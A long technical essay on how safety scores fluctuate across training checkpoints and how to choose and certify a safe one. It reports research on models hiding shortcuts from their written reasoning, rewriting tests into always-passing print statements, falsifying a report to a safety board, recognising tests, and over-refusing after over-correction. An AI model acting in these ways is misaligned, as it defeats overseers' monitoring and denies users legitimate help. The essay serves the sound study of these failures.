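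Pandit and colleagues found faults in the Safe RLHF cost model. In one example, a user writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock, and the language model suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this harmless answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while Pandit and colleagues' own cost model scored it 0.05. They attribute such errors to words like "lock picking" and argue that harmful answers without such words can go undetected.

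They also object to training a cost model on rankings. Five answers to one prompt produce ten pairs to compare but only five safety labels. The comparisons can outweigh the labels, so the cost model may classify a safe answer as unsafe because the other answers were even safer. These false alarms raise the measured cost and therefore λ, which may make the language model too cautious about harmless requests while its undetected harmful answers remain. Their replacement learns from safety labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, so the same problem can still occur.

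*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's account of its safety work on the model, published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, and might have preferred that model to one that was easier to monitor. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

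The episode shows that a measured violation can fall sharply while the behaviour continues in a form the measurement misses. A better controller would not help, because damping the swings in a misleading measurement only makes it look more trustworthy. The episode is not evidence of a multiplier cycle, since Google's account concerns a misplaced penalty.

### What leading developers disclose

There is very little public evidence about whether leading developers use explicit safety multipliers for the models they release. The best-documented multiplier from such a company is the adaptive KL coefficient that OpenAI described in 2019. It limits how far a model drifts from its original version, but a model can stay close to that version and still be harmful.

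Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and research from Anthropic describe using safety-related prompts from adversarial testing during RLHF. These descriptions show that the companies trained on safety data, but not that they adjusted a multiplier to meet a numerical limit. Dai and colleagues also cite Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, as an example of an approach that requires setting the relative weights of reward and cost by hand.

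One of the researchers on the GPT-2 dialogue study worked at Google DeepMind, so people at leading companies know about these methods, but that doesn't show that any company uses them in its products. Companies also keep many training details secret, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that they don't. The oscillations measured in robots and small language models show what could happen if a leading developer used such a multiplier, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does happen.

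### Do fixes for refusal and compliance form a slow loop?

A developer could produce a similar cycle by hand, without a multiplier. A model answers too many dangerous questions, so the developer adds training examples of refusals. The next version refuses harmless questions, so the developer adds examples of helpful answers, and the version after that is too compliant again.

Suppose a developer's model has a harmful-response rate of 5% and the target is 3%, but each correction is 1.5 times as strong as needed. The rate falls to 2% in the next version, then rises to 3.5% in the one after. These swings shrink, but they would grow if each correction were more than twice as strong as needed. If the developer also keeps all the refusal examples from earlier rounds, the old corrections continue to affect training after the original problem is gone, much as λ does.

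The three rounds of Safe RLHF offer a limited test of the pendulum idea. Harmful content declined in the first two rounds, and in the third the answers became more helpful while most of them stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was by then safe enough for training to focus on keeping it harmless. This resembles a controller easing off, but the harm did not return. By the end, human evaluators rated the model well above the original on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Better data can improve both at once, whereas the pendulum idea assumes that a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

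Three rounds are too few to establish or rule out a cycle. Dai and colleagues also changed the prompts, the limit and the multiplier's step size between rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the current model and added the prompts that had succeeded. Any return of violations could therefore have come from these harder prompts rather than from over-correction.

The evidence for a slow loop is therefore thin, although the mechanism is plausible. A proper test would run many successive versions of a model on the same prompts and record harmful answers, needless refusals, and what the developer changed each time. Alternation alone would prove little, because even if the scores varied purely at random, about two-thirds of the versions between the first and the last would be a local high or low.

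## Cycle, drift or noise: how safety scores change between checkpoints

A developer who sees a harmful rate drop and come back up has to work out why before choosing a checkpoint, because even random scores rise and fall. Training may be in a feedback cycle. The model may be drifting, meaning its behaviour changes in one direction as training continues. Or the model may hardly have changed, and the score moved because of measurement noise.

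Which checkpoint to release depends on why the safety scores change. In a cycle, a compliant checkpoint may come just before or after a non-compliant one. If harm is drifting upwards, earlier checkpoints are safer. If the differences are only noise, the checkpoint with the best score is probably no safer than the rest, and its score overstates its safety because of selection bias.

### How much movement noise can produce

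Suppose a checkpoint's true harmful rate is 3%, and the company scores it on 200 prompts with one answer each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the measured rate, is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

On average, six of the 200 answers will be harmful. But about three times in ten, the company will count three or fewer, or nine or more, which gives a measured rate of at most 1.5% or at least 4.5%. Although the model's true rate is exactly at the limit, its measured rate will exceed the limit about four times in ten. Halving the standard error would require 800 prompts.

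In the invented run with checkpoints from step 900 to step 2,100, the harmful rate ranged from 2.1% to 4.4%. If each rate came from about 200 fresh prompts, five checkpoints with identical true rates would show a spread at least that wide about 70% of the time. With 1,000 fresh prompts per checkpoint, that figure falls to about 3%, and the company would have good reason to think the model had changed.

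Developers often score every checkpoint on the same prompts, which hides part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, from data noise, which arises from the choice of prompts. If a model always gives harmful answers to the same 3% of prompts, scoring it repeatedly on the same 200 prompts gives the same rate, but another 200 prompts could give a different rate. If a model instead has a 3% chance of answering any prompt harmfully, its score on 200 prompts typically lands 1.2 percentage points away from 3%, even if the prompts stay the same. Scoring a checkpoint repeatedly on the same prompts therefore measures prediction noise but not data noise. Doing this for two checkpoints can show that they differ on those prompts, but not that they would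 differ on others.

Prediction noise is considerable in safety tests. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging a prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Some noise remains even when the model always picks its most likely next word, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible. *SafeStart* (2026) reran seven models with this setting on 472 harmful requests, shuffling the order each time, and the rate of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 percentage points. That is more than the whole range in the invented run, although a model with a rate near 3% would probably vary less.

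*SafeStart* compares two versions of a model with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose answers changed from safe to harmful or back. Suppose harmful answers to the same 200 prompts rise from 3 to 9 between two checkpoints. If six answers changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If eight changed to harmful and two changed to safe, the net rise would be the same, but the chance figure would be about 11%.

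Averaging scores makes real differences easier to detect. When Wang compared two training runs on coding tasks, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. But averaging over checkpoints can erase a short cycle, so a developer who is looking for one should average several answers from the same checkpoint instead.

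But more answers per prompt can't replace more prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the advice better than others but stayed safer. With 24 test questions and 50 answers to each, the largest safety advantage was 18.8 points on a 100-point harmlessness scale. With 200 questions it was 4.1 points, so most of the apparent advantage came from using so few questions.

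### Telling a cycle from drift

The table shows what a developer would expect to see in each case.

| Check | Noise | Drift | Cycle driven by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same checkpoints on more prompts | Swings shrink | Trend remains | Swings remain |
| Train again with another seed | Highs and lows come at different steps | Same direction, perhaps starting at a different step | Similar swings, perhaps at different steps |
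| Restart from a checkpoint with λ fixed | Swings continue | Trend usually continues | Swings stop |

A regular period suggests a cycle, but random scores can look cyclical too, because they peak every three checkpoints on average. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a real cycle. If the harmful rate cycles every 63 steps and the software saves a checkpoint every 60, each checkpoint falls three steps earlier in the cycle than the one before. The saved scores then trace a slow wave that lasts 1,260 steps, which looks like drift over a few hundred steps. To identify a cycle, a developer needs several checkpoints per cycle and more than one full cycle.

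The quarter-cycle delay between the cost and λ can also be misleading, because λ trails the measured cost even when the measurements are pure noise. The developer therefore has to check whether λ affects the harmful rate in turn, so that the rate falls while λ is above its balancing value and rises while λ is below it. Fixing λ and continuing training from a saved checkpoint tests this directly. In the undamped example, the cost would then move steadily in one direction.

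Retraining a large model with another seed, which changes random choices such as the order of the examples, is expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating the variation between seeds from the last few checkpoints of a single run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across a run's last few checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, these benchmarks measured knowledge and skill. A safety score that cycles during training could differ widely between checkpoints even if every seed produced the same cycle.

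Repeating a run helps little if the test is tiny. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two training runs with identical settings ended with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of only two answers.

Some differences in safety between neighbouring checkpoints are real but follow no pattern. The latest training examples shift the weights slightly, and by chance one checkpoint may end up safer than those around it. Unlike measurement noise, such a difference persists on fresh prompts and after release.

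### Emergent misalignment over training

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the most detailed study of drift across checkpoints, tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters for emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Researchers discovered the effect in 2025, when GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, began to generate statements about wanting to hurt people or take over the world.

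They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and saved a checkpoint every few steps. They also trained a copy on secure code, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety. For example, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 ordinary instructions and saw the success rate of attacks rise from 2.1% to 12.7%. (They compared only the start and the end, so their figures do not show whether the decline was steady.)

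Each of Schreiber and Goldstein's models completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. In one sentence, the speaker had been betrayed. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

Most of the models did not become broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did on both seeds, three others did on one seed, and six did on neither. The remaining model had results for only one seed, which showed no effect. The table covers the seven affected runs. The gap is the secure-code copy's final score minus the insecure-code copy's. The last two columns describe the latest checkpoint classed as safe in the study.

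| Run | Final gap | Step of safe checkpoint | Insecure-coding skill retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

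In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill. The pattern is clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1. With seed 100, its gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, although the model had little left to learn about insecure code. This is drift, since the training had no multiplier and misalignment grew as training continued.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice gave a much worse result. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint that had completed 90% of the learning. One model had no safe checkpoint, and for the other 11 the latest came at step 4 or earlier, after an average of 39% of the learning. The study measured learning here by the fall in training loss, so these percentages are not strictly comparable with those for code. The alignment test covers harm and safety, which the medical examples trained models to disregard, so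 models learned the task and became misaligned at the same time. Early stopping worked better against a less direct effect, a decline in truthfulness. In four of the six cases that had a safe checkpoint by this measure, that checkpoint had completed at least 90% of the learning.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This cut the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 and kept 97.7% of the skill.

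### What counts as a safe checkpoint

To find the safe checkpoint in each run, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the final checkpoint. They stopped at the first one whose alignment did not differ significantly from the secure-code copy's (p ≥ 0.05). But a high p-value can mean either that the gap is small or that the test is too weak to detect a large one.

On seed 100, the study counts DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as unaffected because it finished with a p-value of 0.205, despite a gap of 1.34. Qwen3-235B had a smaller gap, 1.02, but counts as misaligned because its p-value was below 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 10, a gap of 1.34 can have such a high p-value only if at least one of the two copies had fewer than about 50 usable scores, instead of the planned 720. The study excludes samples labeled as code, which probably explains the shortage.

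The same weakness affects one of the five successes. On seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a final gap of 2.29 with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If the measurement at step 36 was equally imprecise, that checkpoint could have passed as safe with a measured gap of 1.7, which is larger than the final gap in either Qwen3-235B run, and both of those runs count as misaligned.

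Searching several checkpoints makes a false pass more likely. A checkpoint whose true gap is twice the standard error passes this test about 48% of the time. If two such checkpoints have independent errors, at least one passes about 73% of the time.

A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 0.5, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. A checkpoint with too few measurements would then fail instead of passing. The comparison would still be relative to the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1. Matching that copy is not a demanding standard, because it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time in a separate test without any hostile instruction.

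### What hostile instructions brought back

That separate test was meant to show whether early stopping had prevented misalignment or only hidden it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation), including some that told the models to be evil or malicious. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and instruction | Secure-code copy | Stopped early | Fully trained |
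|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its related-work section describes the early-stopped Qwen3-235B as behaving like the fully trained model, but its discussion makes the milder claim that hostile prompts bring misalignment back only at rates comparable to those of the secure-code copies.

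The data support the related-work section. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was at most 10 percentage points below the fully trained model but at least 16 above the secure-code copy. Each percentage comes from about 240 answers, with a standard error of roughly 3 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger difference. The milder wording fits only DeepSeek-V3.1. Under system prompts that mentioned code, its secure-code copy gave 60–64% misaligned answers, compared with 36–45% for the early-stopped model.

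For DeepSeek-V3.1, the hostile prompts seem to expose a weakness that fine-tuning on any code can cause. Qwen3-235B had apparently acquired much of the misalignment by the time its training was stopped early, although it passed the ordinary test.

### Published curves from reinforcement learning

The GPT-2 dialogue study remains the clearest evidence of a true cycle in a language model. *RedRFT* (2025) warns that a badly chosen learning rate can make a multiplier oscillate severely during language-model training.

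Reward gaming, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, usually looks like drift. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that answered biomedical questions and received its reward from a second model. The reward levelled off around step 50, but the behaviour kept getting worse. Answers became very short around step 60, the model searched for evidence less from about step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140. A developer who stopped checking when the reward levelled off would have missed most of this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model's reward and its real accuracy rose together at first, but they diverged at step 1,302 and did not converge again.

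Drift can be uneven. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) began by rewriting the tests meant to check their code, then went back to attempting honest solutions. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that always passed, and this method dominated the rest of training. A checkpoint from the honest phase would look safe. The same three phases appeared in both models on all five seeds, so the dip in cheating was not noise. It was not part of a repeating cycle either, because the cheating did not decline a second time.

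Gaming can also level off. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models settled at a cheating rate of 10% on a set of programming problems. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks and found that the onset of gaming depended on the training recipe, the model's initial tendency to cheat, and chance. A stopping point that was early enough in one run may therefore be too late in another.

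Refusal can swing back and forth because developers change the training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% (in relative terms) during reinforcement learning, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, refusal fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%. Beam's developers saw the same reversal across their training iterations, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement-learning data, so the reversal came from moving between two stages that had opposite effects, not from a multiplier responding to the scores.

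Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, deliberately produced such reversals by training a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. Misalignment rose on the harmful advice, fell after only 40 safe examples, and then stayed low even when they returned to the harmful advice, as if the model had become resistant. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A repeatable swing can therefore reflect something other than safety, such as answer length.

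Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how often OLMo 3, an open model, mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. This matters for safety scores because models tend to refuse more harmful requests when they mention being tested. The rate was high after the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply after preference training, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The training data explain at least the high initial rate and the fall. On prompts that both stages used, 21% of the example answers mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the preference data.

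Across ten checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage, the rate rose by about half on average, with ups and downs that broadly coincided across five benchmarks. The benchmarks contain different prompts, so independent measurement errors would not make them move together. The best interpretation is that the rate drifted upward, with real but irregular differences between checkpoints. For the same prompts, the difference in refusal rate between answers that mentioned a test and answers that did not was much more erratic. Each checkpoint's estimate comes from few suitable prompts, so much of that variation could be noise.

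*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracks deception during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated over the run, with no significant net change. This rules out strong drift. Noise is a plausible explanation for the fluctuations, but real swings can't be excluded without repeated scores for each checkpoint.

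Over the same stretch of training, the share of answers in which o3 recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This drift makes the flat deception curve harder to interpret, because later checkpoints may behave differently when they do not detect a test.

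## Choosing a checkpoint: rules, selection bias and fresh tests

When training ends, the developer has a series of checkpoints with noisy scores and usually has to release one of them. The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, which *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes as common practice. The developer can also take the checkpoint with the highest reward among those under the limit, as Spoor and colleagues did on their training curves, or the one with the lowest cost. A more cautious rule is to require several passing checkpoints in a row and take one from that stretch. Finally, the developer can average the weights of several checkpoints to make a new model.

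The table applies these rules to the company's five checkpoints.

| Rule | Choice | Harmful rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Step 2,100 | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| Most helpful under the limit | Step 2,100 | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| Lowest harmful rate | Step 1,500 | 2.1% | 6.9 |
| Later of two passes in a row | Step 1,500 | 2.1% | 6.9 |
| Averaged weights | A new model | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured |

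### What oscillation does to each rule

In an oscillating run, whether the last checkpoint complies depends on when training happens to stop.

The most helpful checkpoint under the limit is usually close to the limit, where the cost changes fastest in a cycle. Measurement noise makes the rule even riskier. Suppose the true harmful rates are those given above, along with 4.4% for step 900 and 3.6% for step 1,800. The company tests each checkpoint on 200 fresh prompts and passes it if at most six answers are harmful. Step 900 passes 22% of the time and step 1,800 passes 42%. Both are more helpful than any checkpoint that truly complies, so the company releases a violating model whenever either passes, which happens about 55% of the time.

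With the same measurements, the lowest-cost rule selects a model that violates the constraint only about one time in ten. When the cost oscillates, the rule selects a checkpoint at the bottom of a swing, where the cost changes slowly and neighbouring checkpoints are similar. But that model is over-corrected and therefore less helpful.

A stricter pass mark is a compromise. If the company allows only three harmful answers in 200 and picks the most helpful checkpoint that passes, the chance of releasing a model that violates the safety constraint falls from 55% to about 9%. But about 36% of the time, no checkpoint passes.

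Requiring several passes in a row works well only if the required stretch suits the length of the cycle. In the undamped example, the cost stays under the limit for about 32 steps at a time. With a checkpoint every ten steps, a developer who requires three passes in a row will find them, with the middle one near the bottom of a swing. A developer who requires five will find none in the first two cycles, which is useful because it shows that compliance in this run never lasts long.

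The result of averaging weights depends on which part of the cycle the average covers. In the undamped example, the model's single weight is also its cost, so averaging over two full cycles gives a model almost exactly at the limit. Averaging only steps 16 to 46 gives a model 0.38 below the limit, and averaging over the next half-cycle gives one well above it. The result is harder to predict with a deep network.

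### How much selection gains in practice

Chang, Zhang and Wu's *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best measurements of what selection achieves. They analysed 60 completed runs in which language models learned mathematics from example solutions. For each run, they chose a checkpoint using between 32 and about 310 validation questions, then measured its accuracy on separate test questions.

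They compared three selection rules. The first picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second picks the checkpoint that most often agrees with the most common answer among all the checkpoints, so it doesn't require the correct answers. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that assigns the highest probability to the reference solutions. The table gives the differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns are for the full set of validation questions.

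| Rule | Gain from using about 310 questions instead of 32 | Gain over validation loss | Gain over last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation data helped. Both rules based on answers beat validation loss, but mostly because validation loss led to checkpoints worse than the last one. Neither of these rules clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data. The same pattern appeared in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, even with 1,024 validation questions. Chang and colleagues call the gain over the last checkpoint unresolved, because the intervals include both a small benefit and a small loss.

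They also measured selection bias directly. In a larger set of 75 runs, they split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was selection bias.

The study measured accuracy, not safety, and its finding that the last checkpoint is a good default may not apply to a run with a safety constraint. In an oscillating run, the last checkpoint may be over the limit about half the time, so selecting a checkpoint is more useful. Selection bias, however, affects any noisy score. With 310 prompts and a true harmful rate of 3%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, a third of the limit.

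The choice of checkpoint may also matter more in reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues argue is so unstable that checkpoints from nearby steps can differ greatly in quality. Their method uses the training log instead of a validation set. During training, the model answers each question eight times, and the software records each answer's reward and probability. To score a checkpoint, they rank the questions from the previous 100 steps by how uncertain the model was, judged by the average probability of the words in its answers, and average the rewards on the most uncertain few per cent. They choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

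They trained three models on three sets of mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks, which gives 12 comparisons for each training set. Their method was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12, while the last checkpoint was best in 2, 2 and 3. This evidence is modest because none of the models had more than a billion parameters, each setting had three runs, and the smallest benchmark has only a few dozen problems. They also used one of the four benchmarks to tune the share of questions to keep, which gives their method an advantage on that benchmark.

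Using the method for a safety constraint would raise a further difficulty, because the score measures the steps before the checkpoint. In the undamped example, a cycle takes 63 steps, so a 100-step score mixes good and bad phases and is a poor guide to the saved model. A shorter window would help, and ten steps worked nearly as well as 100 in one test of the method.

### Twenty checkpoints and a lucky pass

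Selection bias can lead a developer to release an unsafe model even if it measures every checkpoint honestly. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true harmful rate of 5%, which is above the developer's limit of 3%. The developer tests each checkpoint on a separate set of 200 prompts and accepts any that gives at most six harmful answers (3%).

On average, a checkpoint gives ten harmful answers. The chance of six or fewer is about 12%, so a single test catches the violation about seven times out of eight. But the chance that all 20 checkpoints fail is 0.876^20, or about 7%, so at least one passes about 93% of the time. The lowest of the 20 measured rates averages about 2.4%, less than half the true rate. The company would see a checkpoint with a comfortable score and several worse ones around it, much as it would in a real cycle.

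The 93% figure depends on the test results being independent. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, and developers often test them all on the same prompts, so an unusually easy set of prompts improves every score. If all 20 checkpoints gave identical answers, they would pass or fail together, and the chance of a pass would be back at 12%. If they behaved like four independent checkpoints, it would be about 41%. Real runs fall between identical and independent. An oscillating run is probably closer to independent than a settled one, because its checkpoints behave less alike.

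When checkpoints' test results are correlated, a lucky pass is less likely, but it looks more convincing because several checkpoints tend to pass at once. If the tests are independent, the chance that three checkpoints in a row pass somewhere in the run is about 3%. If all 20 checkpoints give identical answers to the same prompts, they pass or fail together, and the chance is 12%. Three passes in a row are therefore much better evidence if each checkpoint was tested on fresh prompts.

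### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

The standard remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and test it once on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. In the example, the chosen checkpoint's expected score is 2.4% on the selection prompts and 5%, its true value, on the new ones.

A fresh test removes the selection bias but not the ordinary noise. If the company again accepts up to six harmful answers out of 200, the model with a 5% harmful rate still passes 12% of the time. A stricter rule would require enough evidence to rule out a violation. If a model's true harmful rate is 3%, the chance of no harmful answers to n prompts is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 99. So if a model answers 99 fresh prompts without a harmful answer, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's harmful rate is below 3%.

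That test needs few prompts but is hard to pass. A model with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail it about 63% of the time. With a larger test of 500 prompts, the company can accept up to eight harmful answers and keep the same confidence. The 1% model then passes 93% of the time, but a model at 2% passes only about a third of the time, even though it is also within the limit. A checkpoint only slightly below the limit therefore needs a very large test to show that it complies.

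The prompts must also be independent of each other for these figures to hold. Ninety-nine rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 99 separate requests.

Some researchers who train robots already separate choosing a checkpoint from testing it. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained each of eight methods ten times on two simulated tasks. In one task a vehicle had to stay in its lane, and in the other a drone had to fly a loop below a ceiling. They used ten episodes to choose one checkpoint from each run, then reported results from 1,000 episodes with that checkpoint. An episode counted as safe only if the robot never broke a limit.

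With a standard multiplier method, the chosen checkpoints were safe in 30.0% of episodes on the lane task and 58.6% on the drone task. On the lane task, at least one of the ten chosen checkpoints was never safe. Choosing a checkpoint from each run evidently did not make this method reliably safe. Yun and colleagues' own method, which corrects each action so that the robot always has a safe way to recover, was safe in every episode.

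Ten episodes are far too few to certify a checkpoint. If all ten are safe, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of episodes are unsafe. With 1,000 safe episodes, that limit falls to 0.3%. On the drone task, a method with a heavy penalty for violations was safe in 99.9% of episodes. At that rate, a ten-episode test would find no unsafe episodes 99% of the time.

The problem is worse when there are many candidates. A checkpoint that is safe in only 70% of episodes has about a 3% chance of being safe in all of ten episodes. If 20 such checkpoints are tested independently, there is a 44% chance that at least one does so. The large test in Yun and colleagues corrects for this luck, but it is weaker evidence of what the next training run would produce, because the 10,000 episodes for each method come from only ten runs.

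### Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm builds the final test into training and may refuse to return a model. *Foundation*, Isaac Asimov's series of novels, supplied the name through its character Hari Seldon, and *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out the framework. The user defines a measure g, which is positive when a model is unsafe, and a tolerated chance of error δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

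Pr( g(returned model) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

For the company, g would be the true harmful rate minus 3%. With δ at 5%, the algorithm may return a model that breaks the limit in at most 5% of uses. It can always meet this requirement by returning "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. The company might then keep its existing model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety test set. It then trains a candidate with a multiplier, much as Safe RLHF does, but with a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay under the limit. This margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test.

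For the safety test, the candidate answers the reserved prompts and a cost model scores the answers. The software calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

upper bound = average + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large m). The algorithm returns the candidate only if this bound is within the limit. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 3. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about −0.04 and the candidate passes. With 500 answers, the bound is about +0.02 and the candidate fails, although its average cost is the same.

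The paper reports that none of its 30 trials with δ at 10% returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the promised rate. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training works but not how well the test rejects bad candidates.

Another experiment tested five upper limits on the average cost, from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single trial, so it is only suggestive.

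The guarantee covers the average score from a cost model on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model misses some harmful answers, the safety test will too. According to the paper, the guarantee can also weaken if users' prompts change over time.

The guarantee also covers only one attempt. A developer whose candidate fails may try the next checkpoint on another 99 prompts, and then another. If 20 checkpoints all have true rates of exactly 3% and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reusing the same prompts after each failure creates a similar problem, because the developer is then using the safety test to choose the checkpoint.

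### Certifying several checkpoints at once

A developer who wants to test many checkpoints can correct for the number of attempts. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general procedure for this, designed for choosing settings of a finished model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The same reasoning applies to a list of checkpoints, as long as the developer draws up the list without looking at the test data.

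For each checkpoint, the developer initially assumes that the true harmful rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance that a model exactly at the limit would score at least as well as the checkpoint did. A small p-value is evidence that the checkpoint complies. To keep the chance of passing any violating checkpoint to at most 5% across 20 checkpoints, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most 5% / 20, or 0.25%. This bound holds even if the results are correlated, so the developer can use the same prompts for all 20.

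A checkpoint that gives no harmful answers needs 197 prompts to meet this standard, compared with 99 for a single test. The company may then release any checkpoint that passes, and can use the same data to choose the most helpful one, because the guarantee covers all the checkpoints at once.

The Bonferroni correction gets stricter as the list grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The developer puts the checkpoints in order beforehand, tests them one at a time at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Every checkpoint before that failure is certified. The company could use its selection prompts to order the checkpoints from lowest to highest harmful rate, then test them in that order on new prompts and release the most helpful one that passed. The chance of certifying any violating checkpoint is at most 5%, because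 this can happen only if the first violating checkpoint passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance.

| Method | Prompts needed with no harmful answers | Harmful answers allowed in 500 | Chance that a model at 1% passes with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh test of a chosen checkpoint | 99 | 8 | 93% |
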